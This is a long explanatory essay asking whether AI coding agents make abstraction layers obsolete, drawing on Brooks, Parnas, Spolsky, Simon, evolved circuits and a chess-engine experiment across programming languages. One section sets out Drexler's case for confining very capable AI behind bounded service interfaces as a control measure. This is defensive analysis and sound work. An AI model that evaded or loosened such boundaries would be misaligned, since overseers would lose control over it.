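# Are abstraction layers obsolete once AI can handle complexity directly?

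## What abstraction layers are and why some say AI makes them obsolete

An abstraction layer is a part of a system that hides the detail beneath it and offers a simpler way to use it. The term comes from computing, where almost every program rests on a stack of them, but people also deal with one another through similar arrangements, such as banks, prices, management hierarchies and statutory rights. Some engineers and executives now argue that many of these layers exist only to make up for the limits of human minds, and that AI that can work with the detail directly makes them unnecessary.

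### One payment, from the button down

Suppose a customer buys a kettle for 30 euros in an online shop's app. The app is the top layer, where the customer sees an amount and taps a "Pay" button. The shop's programmers wrote a few lines of code for what should happen after the tap. The code that detects the tap, runs those lines and redraws the screen comes from a framework, a large body of ready-made code that also fixes the structure of the programs that use it.

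The programmers' lines then call a library, which is ready-made code that many programs share. The library encrypts the amount and the card details and sends them to a payment company. Nobody at the shop needs to know how the money moves. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly credits services such as Stripe and Apple Pay with opening a difficult, high-stakes task to people "with minimal programming expertise". The shop does need to know the service's interface, or API, which is the set of requests a component accepts and the replies it guarantees. Here the request is roughly "charge this card 30 euros", and the reply is that the charge went through or that it failed. The code and procedures behind the interface that carry out the request are the implementation.

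All of this code is text in some programming language, so adding delivery to the bill may take one readable line, `total = price + delivery`. A processor cannot run that line. A program called a compiler first translates this source code into machine code, or binary, which tells the processor to fetch the numbers at two memory addresses, add them, and store the sum at a third. (With some languages, the translation happens while the program runs.) Programmers used to do this translation by hand. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* retells how Grace Hopper got tired of copying memory addresses and wrote a compiler called A-0 in 1952. "I had a running compiler and nobody would touch it," Hopper recalled. Colleagues had told her that computers could only do arithmetic.

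At each of these layers, the people who use the layer can ignore what lies beneath it. The people who maintain the lower layers can change them without asking anyone above, as long as the interface stays the same. For example, the payment company can rewrite its fraud checks and the shop's code will still work.

The kettle buyer's tap also relies on social layers. The bank offers a card and a balance, which hide the messages between banks, the settling of debts a day or two later, and the rules on how much capital a bank must keep. The price lets the buyer compare kettles without learning about the steel, shipping or wages behind them. If the kettle arrives broken, consumer law in most countries gives the buyer a claim to a repair or refund, which the buyer can press without having read the statute or knowing which court would hear the case. Like software abstractions, these layers give people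 something simple to use and hide complexity they don't need to follow. The comparison is loose, since nobody designed the price of a kettle as an interface, and a judge reads a law quite differently from the way a compiler processes code.

### The argument and its two premises

For about seventy years programmers met each growth in complexity with another layer. O'Reilly's history runs from wiring circuits, through flipping switches to enter binary, to assembly language (readable names for machine instructions), then compiled languages, operating systems and web frameworks. At each step most programmers could forget something that their predecessors had to know, and at each step there were more programmers than before. The recent argument runs the other way: the complexity stays and the layers come out. In premise form:

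1. Layers exist because people cannot hold a whole system in mind.
2. AI can.
3. So people no longer need the layers.

Steve Faulkner makes the argument that AI makes abstraction layers obsolete most plainly in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, his February 2026 account of a project at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. He writes that most software abstractions exist "because humans need help", and that AI can hold the system in view and write the code. In August, Stanford computer scientists Stuart Sul and Chris Ré called abstraction a "cognitive offloader" in *Retire the Abstractions*, meaning that a layer spares its user from holding the detail in mind.

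The conclusion follows only if "because" in the first premise means "only because". Traffic lights exist partly because drivers cannot see round corners, but cars that could would still need some rule about who goes first. Faulkner makes the claim only about "most" abstractions, and adds that it is not yet clear which ones are foundational and which were "just crutches for human cognition". The strict argument therefore claims more than Faulkner does, and much of the disagreement is about how many abstractions the first premise covers.

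The second premise is much stronger than it was a year ago because coding agents have improved. These are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counts three jumps in their ability since November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was the first model he found generally right by default when it ran in Anthropic's coding agent. The Fable models of June and July could take a goal and a set of tools and keep working until they reached a solution. In September and October the models became good at 3D modelling and games. When Willison told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a dull strategy game a lot more fun, it spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. By late November,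 in his experience, Claude Fable 5.2 could build any software that a person can imagine and clearly describe. Size is no longer much of an obstacle either. Willison quotes the software entrepreneur Paul Dix on a million-line program that AI wrote, then refined over a couple of months, and that now runs on millions of developers' machines.

An agent can search files as it goes, so it hardly matters whether a model can hold a million lines at once. The remaining limits have more to do with directing the agent and checking its work. Dix's example was a translation from one programming language to another, so the AI had an oracle, which is an independent way to tell whether an output is right, such as a test suite, a reference program or a proof checker. Dix thinks dwelling on that undersells the achievement, but in his own summary he still makes it a condition that someone builds a way to verify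 the work. Faulkner, using the models available in February, had to correct course regularly because some changes looked right but did not match the original framework's behavior. In August, Sul and Ré still had to tell their agents which low-level chip instructions to use. On 2 December, Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, described agents working on software in parallel, with verification becoming the biggest bottleneck.

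### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that AI makes layers obsolete mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one version does little for the others.

The mildest version is that *some particular layers are now dispensable*. Faulkner holds this view after directing an AI that rebuilt most of the interface of Next.js, a popular web framework, on a different foundation in under a week. So do Sul and Ré, who last year built a layer to help them write a very intricate program for graphics chips, and this year wrote another such program without one. They expect the special-purpose languages for programming those chips, including their own ThunderKittens, to become dispensable next, "probably next year, or maybe sooner". They think this will stop at some lower layer, where an abstraction does no offloading and is purely a contract, meaning an agreed promise about behaviour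 that others rely on. They add that they can't yet see where that layer is.

A bolder version is that *readable source code is dispensable*. In *The End of Programming* (2023), the computer scientist Matt Welsh predicted that trained AI models would replace most software, and that AI would write any simple programs still worth having. The shop's fraud check, for example, would be a model that had learned from examples, with no written rules to read. Welsh set no firm date. AI has since come to write programs, including ones that are far from simple, but models mostly haven't replaced programs, and so far AI has produced a great deal more ordinary code.

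Elon Musk expects AI to produce programs without source code. He told staff at xAI, his AI company, about this at a meeting that Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates to 11 February. According to the transcript in *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), he expected people to stop writing code altogether, possibly by the end of 2026, because "the AI just creates the binary directly". He said the binary would be much more efficient than anything a compiler can make, and that coding was an intermediate step that would "probably" be unnecessary by then.

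As of 5 December 2026, with fewer than four weeks left in the year, people have not stopped bothering with code, though someone may well have got a model to produce a small binary directly. The evidence is indirect, but much of it comes from Musk's own products. In July xAI gave its assistant Grok a Build Mode that turns a plain-language request into code with a live preview, according to 杨's report in the Chinese financial press, *xAI推出AI编程产品*. In December SpaceX, which now includes xAI, put the name Grok Build on the coding tool Cursor. Coding agents are also made of source code themselves. OpenAI's agent, Codex, had 950,933 lines of Rust when Willison (2026) looked in July.

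At the same meeting, Musk also forecast that Grok's coding model would be state of the art in two to three months. Ten weeks later, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff were using rival tools such as Claude instead. In August Musk repeated that AI would do away with source code, and GRYOnline.pl's *„Pozbyć się kodu źródłowego” to według Elona Muska kolejny krok AI* reported that critics said knowledge of how programs work would be lost too. On 31 August he forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared this with Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025.

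A missed date does not refute the idea, but there is a better objection. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* points out that compilers already turn source code into binary in milliseconds, and do so deterministically, so the same text gives the same result every time. If so, Musk's proposal saves very little work and removes the text that people can read and correct. Hein (2026), in *Will AI Replace Programmers?*, reported a similar reply to Musk, that someone still has to understand, update, test and fix the software.

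Sul and Ré weaken the objection to skipping to binary, though they do not argue for doing so. Programmers already let the compiler reorder and rewrite their work in ways that no one on the team could identify, and they accepted this because the compiler was right more often than they were. An AI that translates intentions for the machine would then differ from a compiler only in degree. The comparison seems weakest at the input, because a compiler starts from text with a fixed meaning, whereas a request in English leaves gaps that something has to fill. AI may also be making readable code more valuable. Several times a day, Willison (2026) asks a model to fetch some program's source and explain how a part of it works. Most people, even expert programmers, could never justify the time to do that reading themselves.

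The furthest-reaching version is that *social institutions are dispensable too*. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia defend part of this view in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They argue that management layers exist to pass information along and that AI can now do this, so a company has "no need for a permanent middle management layer". The essay appeared on 31 March 2026, weeks after Dorsey had cut Block's staff by 40%, as Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune*. It discusses only companies, not prices or laws, and it leaves ethical and high-stakes decisions to people. But this form of argument deserves close scrutiny, because someone could easily use it to claim that prices are unnecessary too, on the grounds that they sum up information no buyer could gather but an AI could.

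### The reply

In its strongest and shortest form, the reply is that the first premise is false. Layers reduce how much anyone has to think about, but they also settle what separate parties can expect of each other, put testing and repair in one shared place, and give people something to check and somebody to hold responsible. All of this is still needed when one party becomes cleverer. An AI that understood every line of the payment company's code would still not know what the company will do next month, unless the company had committed to something. A buyer who understands consumer law perfectly still needs a court when the shop refuses to pay.

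People who want to remove layers concede a fair amount of this. Faulkner's project kept the old framework's interface, borrowed its tests and relied on an existing build tool, and Faulkner says it would have worked much less well if any one of these had been missing. Sul and Ré observe that when ten teams use one library, they all test the same behaviour and the benefit compounds, whereas ten teams with custom code each have their own problems.

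The worry about checking is harder to state precisely, but Florian Herrengt, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), illustrates it. A team is trying for the fourth time to fix a strange bug. Someone asks the colleague who worked on the feature where its data comes from. The colleague doesn't know and asks Claude. They watch a wall of text appear, and neither can tell whether any of it is true. This scene doesn't show how common the problem is, and a better model might fix the bug. Sul and Ré would say the team was checking the wrong thing anyway, since trust should move up to the oracle and the specification (a statement of what a system must do, separate from how it does it). That answer works for teams that have both, but many have neither.

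### Questions to put to any layer

Whether a given framework, service or department can be removed depends on the particular layer, so it can't be decided from the general argument. The questions below are in a convenient order that none of these writers proposed, though some of the questions are theirs.

1. What does the layer do besides sparing people the detail? This is Faulkner's question about crutches and foundations, put to one layer at a time.
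2. Does AI in fact work better without it? A layer that people built for themselves may help a machine as well.
3. Once the layer is gone, what will show that the result is right? Sul and Ré would retire a layer only when they have "an oracle that outlives it".
4. If many parties share the layer, what else do they get from it? With the payment service, somebody else repairs the faults, and a contract settles who bears the loss when a charge goes wrong.
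5. If it coordinates people, as a hierarchy or a price does, does it only carry information, or does it also settle disputes and give people reasons to act?
6. If it is a law or a public body, who had the right to set it up, and who may change it?
7. What must people still be able to check, stop or correct, and which identifiable person or body will have to explain the outcome and bear its consequences?

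## Listing the jobs a layer does

The payment company's interface spares the kettle shop's programmers from learning how card networks work. It also does at least four other jobs that have little to do with how much anyone has to remember. Most of the jobs listed below appear in the classic papers on software design, though no single writer lists them in this form.

| Job | At the kettle shop | Why anyone needs it |
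|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | Programmers charge cards without learning how banks settle debts | The builder cannot hold the whole system in mind |
| Confining a change or a failure | The payment company rewrites its fraud checks and the shop's code still works | Systems change, builders make mistakes, and repairs cost something |
| Portability | The same app runs on several makes of phone | Machines differ, and people replace them |
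| A fixed agreement between parties | Both companies know what "declined" means and what each does next | Neither party controls the other or knows its plans |
| A place to check and assign responsibility | The record of requests and replies shows on which side a charge went missing | Someone has to find the fault and answer for it |

Cognitive offloading is the only job that exists because the builder's mind is limited. An AI that could keep every detail of card payments in view would need less of it, though only experiments can show how much less. It would still have to deal with other companies, other machines and its own mistakes. Checking also depends on human limits, but those of the person who has to answer for the work. A more capable builder doesn't ease those limits and probably strains them, because there is more work to check.

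Someone who wants to remove a layer because AI can handle the detail has addressed only one of the five jobs in the table. The other four may not be obstacles, if the layer never did them or something else now does, but someone has to check.

### The difficulty that better tools remove

The best case for removing layers comes from *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), which divides the difficulties of software into essential ones, which belong to the problem itself, and accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day. In the shop's program, choosing which memory address holds the delivery charge is an accidental difficulty. Deciding whether a customer who returns the kettle gets that charge back is essential, and somebody has to do it whatever language the program is written in.

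Brooks thought the greatest gains so far had come from removing accidental difficulties. He wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold improvement in productivity. They did this by freeing programmers from bits, registers and branches, a whole level of complexity "that was never inherent in the program at all". If an AI copes with registers and branches effortlessly, nobody needs a language for the job of hiding them.

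Brooks supplied this argument while defending a different claim, that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. If accidental difficulties take up two fifths of the working week, removing all of them makes the work go about 1.7 times as fast. He reasoned that a tenfold gain would require those difficulties to take up more than nine tenths of all effort, and he doubted that they did.

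Brooks expected little from artificial intelligence for the same reason, since the hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". That forecast now looks wrong. He was writing about expert systems (programs that applied rules collected from specialists) and speech recognition. Current agents also do a good deal of the specification, design and testing that he counted as the essence. When Claude Opus 5.5 spent twelve hours playtesting and rebalancing Willison's strategy game, much of that work was deciding what to say. AI no longer works only on the accidents, so the nine-tenths limit does not cap what it can contribute.

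Another part of the paper has held up better. Brooks observed that much of software's complexity is arbitrary, and that programmers inherit it from the institutions and systems their program has to fit. Interfaces differ only because different people designed them. Redesigning the software alone can't remove this complexity, which Brooks counted as essential difficulty. At the kettle shop, this would include the payment company's error codes, each country's tax rules and the hour at which the bank closes its books for the day. An AI can learn all of these faster than a person can, but it can't change them from the shop's side.

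### Hidden detail that comes back

An abstraction layer rarely spares people all of the detail beneath it. The programmer Joel Spolsky proposed a law about this on his blog, Joel on Software, in 2002: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

His main example was the way data crosses the internet. Under IP, the underlying method, pieces of a message may vanish, arrive damaged or arrive out of order. TCP is a layer on top of IP that checks what has arrived, requests missing pieces again and puts everything in order, so that programs above it can treat the connection as reliable. But TCP can't get a message through a cut cable, and on an overloaded network the message may arrive so slowly that the user notices the network TCP was supposed to hide.

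Spolsky found the same thing in databases. In SQL, a programmer states what data to fetch and the database decides how to fetch it. Yet some database servers answered far faster if the programmer added a third condition that already followed from the first two. A programmer who knew only SQL could not have guessed this. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", because sooner or later one of them leaks and the programmer needs to understand what is underneath.

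An agent that already knows the lower layer can deal with a leak when it occurs, so its user gets the work saved by the abstraction without having to learn what is beneath it. This weakens the argument for removing a leaky layer on the grounds that people who have to learn the lower one anyway could just as well work in it. AI makes leaky layers easier to do without, but also easier to keep. Spolsky had only human programmers in mind, so we can't tell from his essay which effect is larger.

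TCP also mixes several of these jobs, and very little of it is there to make up for a poor memory. An AI that understood IP perfectly would still need software to do the work of resending lost pieces of data, and the sending and receiving computers would still have to agree on how to number the pieces.

*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a reply that appeared the same week, accepts Spolsky's practical advice but objects to the idea that abstractions fail. On this view, an abstraction is an idea, like a specification. The implementation can fall short of it, or somebody can pick the wrong abstraction for the purpose, but the idea itself can't fail. This distinction helps when judging a particular layer. SQL specifies which rows a query returns but not how long it takes, so the slow query still meets the specification. Many leaks are of this sort. Anyone thinking of removing or relying on a layer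 would do well to write down what it guarantees, because users often depend on behaviour that nobody guaranteed.

### Confining a change

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) designed the same small program twice to show that how people divide a program determines how far a later change spreads. The program makes an index. It takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end until it has every rotation. Then it prints all the rotations in alphabetical order, so that a reader can look up a book under any word of its title. For example, *The Architecture of Complexity* would also appear as "Architecture of Complexity The" and "Complexity The Architecture of".

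The first design follows the order of the work. One module reads the lines into memory, another works out the rotations, another sorts them, another prints them, and a fifth calls the others in turn. They all read from the same tables in memory. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program this way.

Parnas began the second design with a list of decisions that someone might later want to change, and gave each module one decision to hide. Only the line-storage module depends on how the letters are stored in memory. Every other module has to call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word of line five. Parnas called this information hiding.

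If somebody changes how letters are packed into memory, every module has to change in the first design, but only line storage does in the second. Sorting entries only as they are needed is awkward in the first design because the printing module needs a finished list. In the second, no other module depends on when the sorting happens. But the second design has no advantage when the format of the incoming text changes, since that affects one module in either design.

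For a program this size, none of this would probably matter to an AI that could rewrite the whole program in a minute. Parnas said that a good programmer could write it in a week or two and that none of the difficulties behind modular design were important at that scale. He was using it as a stand-in for a large system. In a large system, data already exist in the old format and other people's programs read them, so rewriting one program does not finish the change, however quickly it is done.

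Parnas also noted that the two designs could produce identical programs once assembled. He still counted them as different systems, because the runnable form is used only to run the program, and people use other forms to change, document and understand it. If AI wrote binary with no source code, as Musk forecasts, the next person or agent to update the tax rules would need some other record of which decisions belong together.

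A layer can also exist in the source code but not in the program the machine runs. Parnas worried that his second design would run slowly because the program would keep jumping between modules. He proposed a tool that would merge separately written modules, so that the divisions might not be visible in the final code. Compilers now do a lot of this merging. Slowness is therefore a weaker reason to delete a layer from the source than it first appears, though the special-purpose layers for graphics chips may be an exception.

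Parnas used "module" to mean a "responsibility assignment" rather than a piece of program. The boundary between modules determines who decides what. In the first design, groups would have to agree on the layout of complicated tables before any of them could get far. In the second, they need to agree only on function names and what each function takes, so they can start much earlier. The groups need not be human, since several agents working in parallel also have to agree on something before they can build parts that fit.

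An agreement can also fix too much. Parnas admitted that he had made a mistake in his second design by specifying the order in which the rotation module would list its rotations, although the other modules didn't need that guarantee. This ruled out versions that produced the rotations in alphabetical order from the start. Each guarantee in an interface limits the implementer's freedom, so a layer full of needless guarantees is a fair candidate for removal, or at least trimming.

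### Confining a failure

A layer can also limit the damage from accidents, as opposed to deliberate changes. The standard argument for this comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon. His paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about 1,000 parts each. Customers kept phoning, and whenever Tempus put down an unfinished watch to answer, it fell to pieces and he had to start again. Hora built stable assemblies of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger assembly, and joined ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he was interrupted, he lost only the small assembly he was working on, so he prospered while Tempus lost his shop.

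The size of the advantage follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance of an interruption while the watchmaker adds a part, and *n* the number of parts in the assembly. To get *k* parts in place, the watchmaker first has to get *k* − 1 in place and then take one more step, which with probability *p* sends everything back to zero. If E(k) is the expected number of steps, then E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + p·E(k). Solving this from zero parts up to *n* gives

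E(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

With a 1% chance of interruption at each step, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora completes 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself) at about 10.6 steps each, or roughly 1,170 steps. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast.

Simon's own figure was about 4,000. He multiplied three ratios: Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies, Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against 5), and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each success. In doing so, he assumes Hora takes about five steps per attempt, but nine out of ten attempts succeed and take the full ten, which explains most of the twofold difference.

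The parable is more informative about AI if the worker improves. In the figures below, only the setting in the top row is Simon's. The rest come from putting other values into the formula, and the last column adds a workshop that uses assemblies of up to a hundred parts.

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts | Steps in one piece | Steps in assemblies of 10 | Steps in assemblies of up to 100 |
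|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | about 2.3 million | about 1,170 | about 1,740 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | about 1,052 | about 1,111 | about 1,015 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | about 3 × 10⁴⁷ | about 1.11 million | about 1.02 million |

With a worker a hundred times better, Hora's layers no longer save work, because the 110 extra joins take more steps than interruptions would have wasted. The argument for obsolescence is therefore correct for layers of that size, but the best choice in that row still has layers, with bigger blocks. A better worker should use fewer, thicker layers before giving them up. Building a 1,000-part watch as a single piece is best only at something like one interruption per million parts, when interruptions waste about half a step on average and any split adds at least one.

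In the last row, the same good worker has almost no chance of finishing a million-part system without layers. The difficulty depends roughly on the number of parts multiplied by the chance of interruption at each one. A worker can build in one piece when that product is far below one, but not when it is far above one. AI has been cutting the error rate, but people have also been asking it for larger systems, so better workers alone don't determine whether the product rises or falls.

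Simon warned against taking his number seriously. He thought his assumptions were unrealistic and probably understated the advantage of layers, since a large unfinished assembly would be more fragile than the model allows. Other simplifications tend to overstate that advantage. In the model, joining two assemblies takes a single step, with no disagreement over the interface and no poorly fitting parts. An interruption also destroys everything unfinished, whereas a programmer or an agent can save a copy after each step and go back to it. If Tempus could have saved copies, he would have had much of Hora's protection without building assemblies.

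Saved copies help only if somebody can tell which of them is good, and the model assumes that Hora's finished assemblies are sound. Simon illustrates this problem with another example, a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and needs about 500. The clicks help because they show that a part is right before the whole is finished, and they would help however much the burglar could remember. A layer that someone can test on its own has the same benefit.

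A layer loses little by hiding detail only where little crosses its boundary. Simon illustrated this with a building that has thick outer walls, fairly good walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the building takes days. Over the short run one room hardly affects another, and over the long run only each room's average temperature matters, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. A layer whose boundary follows one of the walls between rooms can leave out most of the detail behind it, but one whose boundary cuts through a room will constantly expose details it was meant to hide.

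Simon believed that such systems were common in nature, because complex things built from stable parts have time to evolve. But he also suggested that complex systems without this structure may exist and largely escape our notice, because following all their interactions would be beyond human memory and computation. He left open whether the world is layered or only looks that way to us. If the layers come partly from how we see the world, then something with a different kind of mind, or no mind, ought to come up with designs that don't have our layers.

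### Layers without human minds

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes one such design, a circuit produced by simulated evolution on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. Engineers treat every voltage on such a chip as either 0 or 1 and ignore what happens in between. This digital abstraction is one of the lowest layers in computing, and almost everything above depends on it.

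The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells, with no clock and no outside components. A cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones in any obvious way. Thompson's program made 50 random configurations, loaded each into the chip, and measured how much the output voltage differed between the tones. It then bred the next generation mainly from the better ones, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations the output was clean. The run took two to three weeks and needed no work from Thompson, who was busy with another project.

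The cells were not doing logic, and the voltages at intermediate stages varied in patterns that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. He fixed as many cells as he could to constant values and found that only 32 mattered. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

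This is good evidence for the first premise of the obsolescence argument. Thompson explained that human engineers could not have designed the circuit on paper because they would have had to solve equations for every interaction between every piece of metal and silicon. Engineers instead break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Evolution didn't need to do this because it only had to try a circuit and measure the result. In this case the digital abstraction was a crutch for human cognition, and the circuit probably used much less silicon without it than a human design would have.

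The circuit lost portability. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures that had occurred during the experiment and made errors outside it. Thompson expected it to fail on another chip of the same type, though he tested it only on a different region of the same chip. The best configuration did about 7% worse there. Another member of the population was almost perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

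Instead of restoring the abstraction, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from separate batches and at different temperatures and voltages, so that only configurations that worked on all of them would score well. He wasn't certain that this would succeed. Portability would then come from a test that includes the differences between chips, rather than from a layer that hides them. Sul and Ré make a similar suggestion about software. They think a codebase only looks portable, because it depends on a language, a hardware target and its team's conventions, whereas a different worker can turn a description of what somebody wants into new code for a different machine. This seems right where generating code takes little effort and a good test exists. But the testing has to be repeated on each new machine, and whatever the tests leave out can go wrong in a new way each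 time.

Thompson's circuit had no visible modules, and his procedure gave no advantage to tidy wiring. In real organisms, though, wiring uses material and energy, and it delays signals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether selection for less wiring is enough to produce modules. They evolved small simulated networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image, four pixels on the left and four on the right, contained a certain kind of pattern. In half of the runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other half, it also weakly favoured shorter connections, with length counting only a quarter of the time.

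After 25,000 generations, the networks penalized for connections were much more modular, scoring 0.42 against 0.18 on a standard measure of how far connections cluster within groups. In 56% of the runs with the penalty, the network had separate modules for the left and right inputs, which never happened without the penalty. The penalized networks also answered better. When the researchers then changed the task to "is there a pattern on either side?", the penalized networks adapted in a median of 3 generations, against 65 for the others.

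Clune and colleagues also explained the difference. Very many tangled networks solve the task perfectly, and selection for performance alone does not push evolution away from them. The perfect networks with the lowest connection penalty are modular, so adding the penalty pushes evolution towards them. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that penalizing connections also leads modules to nest inside larger modules. Without the penalty, hierarchy did not evolve even on hierarchical tasks. Hierarchy also made networks adapt faster, even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

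Modules can also arise in other ways. Before this work, the leading explanation was that environments keep changing while their subproblems stay the same, and Clune and colleagues found the most modularity when they combined changing goals with connection costs. Either way, no designer had to understand the network. Confining a change is useful in itself, and costs unrelated to human memory can produce structure that does it.

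The evidence does not yet amount to a defence of software layers. A module in these networks is a cluster of connections with no interface, and nobody outside it relies on it staying the same. The researchers also chose the penalty for each connection. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is probably the time and money it spends reading other files, waiting for other agents and rerunning tests after a change. That burden falls as models get cheaper, and in some systems it could fall far enough that tangled code becomes the better choice. Thompson's circuit evolved with no such penalty and no reward for being easy to change.

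### Bounded services for very capable AI

The evolved circuit and the simulated networks came from blind search, which is a poor guide to how a highly intelligent builder would work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even AI far beyond human level would mostly take the form of many services with bounded tasks, rather than the single mind with its own goals that people often picture. A translation service, for example, could be better than any human translator and know a great deal about the world, yet only translate. The collection of services would grow, with some services developing new ones, and agents would be one kind of product among others.

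Part of Drexler's argument is that developers get broad capabilities most easily by composing focused ones, much as software engineers already do, and that development naturally produces structured systems. The structure comes from putting components together, so no one has to divide up a finished system. If he is right, layers will persist among machines for the same reasons that Parnas gave for teams of people.

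The other part is about control. Drexler accepts that the inside of a trained model is opaque and may remain so, but people can still limit what the model can do by deciding what information and resources cross its boundary. Services can also compete with and check each other. Such a boundary becomes more useful as the model behind it becomes more capable and harder to understand, whereas cognitive offloading becomes less useful. Drexler expects these boundaries to reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI but not to solve it.

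Developments since 2019 only partly fit Drexler's account. Companies sell AI as a service behind an interface, and agents do much of their work by calling separate tools. But a single general model can now write a game's code, design the game and play-test it, whereas Drexler's account implies more specialised parts. This seems to weaken the engineering argument, because composing narrow systems has not been the only way to get broad ability. The control argument is less affected, because it gives people a reason to draw a boundary around a general model even where doing so isn't more efficient. Drexler presents the account as partly a description and partly a recommendation, and on this evidence the recommendation is better supported.

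## Testing whether AI works better with or without the layer

There are theoretical reasons to expect that machines need some layers too, but anyone can also test a particular layer with a particular agent. Suppose the kettle shop has its own small library that wraps the payment company's interface, and a manager proposes deleting it and letting an agent write the payment requests directly. The shop makes two copies of its code, one with the library and one without, and gives the same agent the same job in each, such as adding gift cards. The agent needs the payment company's documentation in both copies, so that the test shows whether it can handle the interface's details rather than whether it can guess them.

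The same tests then have to score both results, and should check only what the finished shop does, such as whether it charges the right card the right amount. A test that calls the deleted library would fail every program written without it. Agents' results also vary from run to run, so one attempt in each copy proves very little.

It helps to separate three results: whether the program works, how much work it took to write, and how easily an agent that didn't write it can change it later. Experiments from 2026 show that one of these can improve while another gets worse, and that a careless test can go wrong unnoticed.

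### Seventeen languages and one game

Musk expects one layer, readable programming languages, to disappear. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) quote his prediction and ask whether the choice of language still matters when an agent does the programming. Between February and April 2026, Acher had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, build 34 chess engines (programs that play chess) in 17 languages. The languages included Java, Rust, the old business language COBOL, the typesetting language LaTeX, and Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. Acher asked the agents to build a working engine and then to make it stronger, but never named an algorithm.

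Chess suits such a comparison because the scoring doesn't depend on the language. The rules determine which moves are legal, and games against known opponents give an Elo rating. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

Every language produced at least one working engine. For several, including APL, Lean 4 and pure TeX, Acher and Jézéquel could find no earlier open-source engine of comparable scope. The engines were far from equally strong, though. Acher and Jézéquel managed to rate 27 of them under a single set of conditions, and only engines in Java and Rust, both mainstream compiled languages, reached the band from 1,900 to 2,100. Strength, cost and the agents' own estimates went together only loosely, as a selection shows:

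| Engine | Agent's own rating | Measured rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 2,212 | 2,096 | $2 |
| Rust, from scratch | 1,879 | 1,989 | $103 |
| Rust, translated from the Java engine | none | 1,922 | $472 |
| Ruby | 1,840 | 1,753 | $48 |
| COBOL, translated from the Java engine | none | 1,404 | $344 |
| Assembly | 2,481 | 1,403 | $66 |
| APL | 1,040 | 686 | $156 |

The measured ratings have margins of error of about ±55 to ±205 points. The costs are based on one standard rate for all the agents' usage, so they are comparable but are not what anyone paid. Acher and Jézéquel put a typical engine in a mainstream language at about $2 to $30, although their full results run up to $115, with a median near $40. Engines in languages such as COBOL and Brainfuck cost about $60 to $480. There are cheaper exceptions, such as a $1.49 engine in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. Acher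 and Jézéquel think the cost depended more on how many times the agent repeated the cycle of playing games and fixing faults than on the language.

The two translations come closest to the test described above because they kept the design and changed only the language. The Java engine kept most of its strength when translated into Rust but lost about 700 points when translated into COBOL.

Working closer to the machine didn't help much. The assembly engine was no better than the two C engines (1,402 and 1,440), and a Ruby engine beat all three, even though it examined only about 20,000 positions a second while the fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million. This doesn't test Musk's prediction directly, since Acher never asked for binary without source code. But if removing the higher layers brought large gains in efficiency, the assembly engine should have shown some of them.

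The Brainfuck engines reveal more about what an agent does when a layer is missing. Brainfuck has no variables and no direct way to look up a given square of the board. In one session, the agent built itself a more convenient layer to work in by writing about 7,400 lines of Python that track where everything is in memory and generate 5.6 megabytes of Brainfuck.

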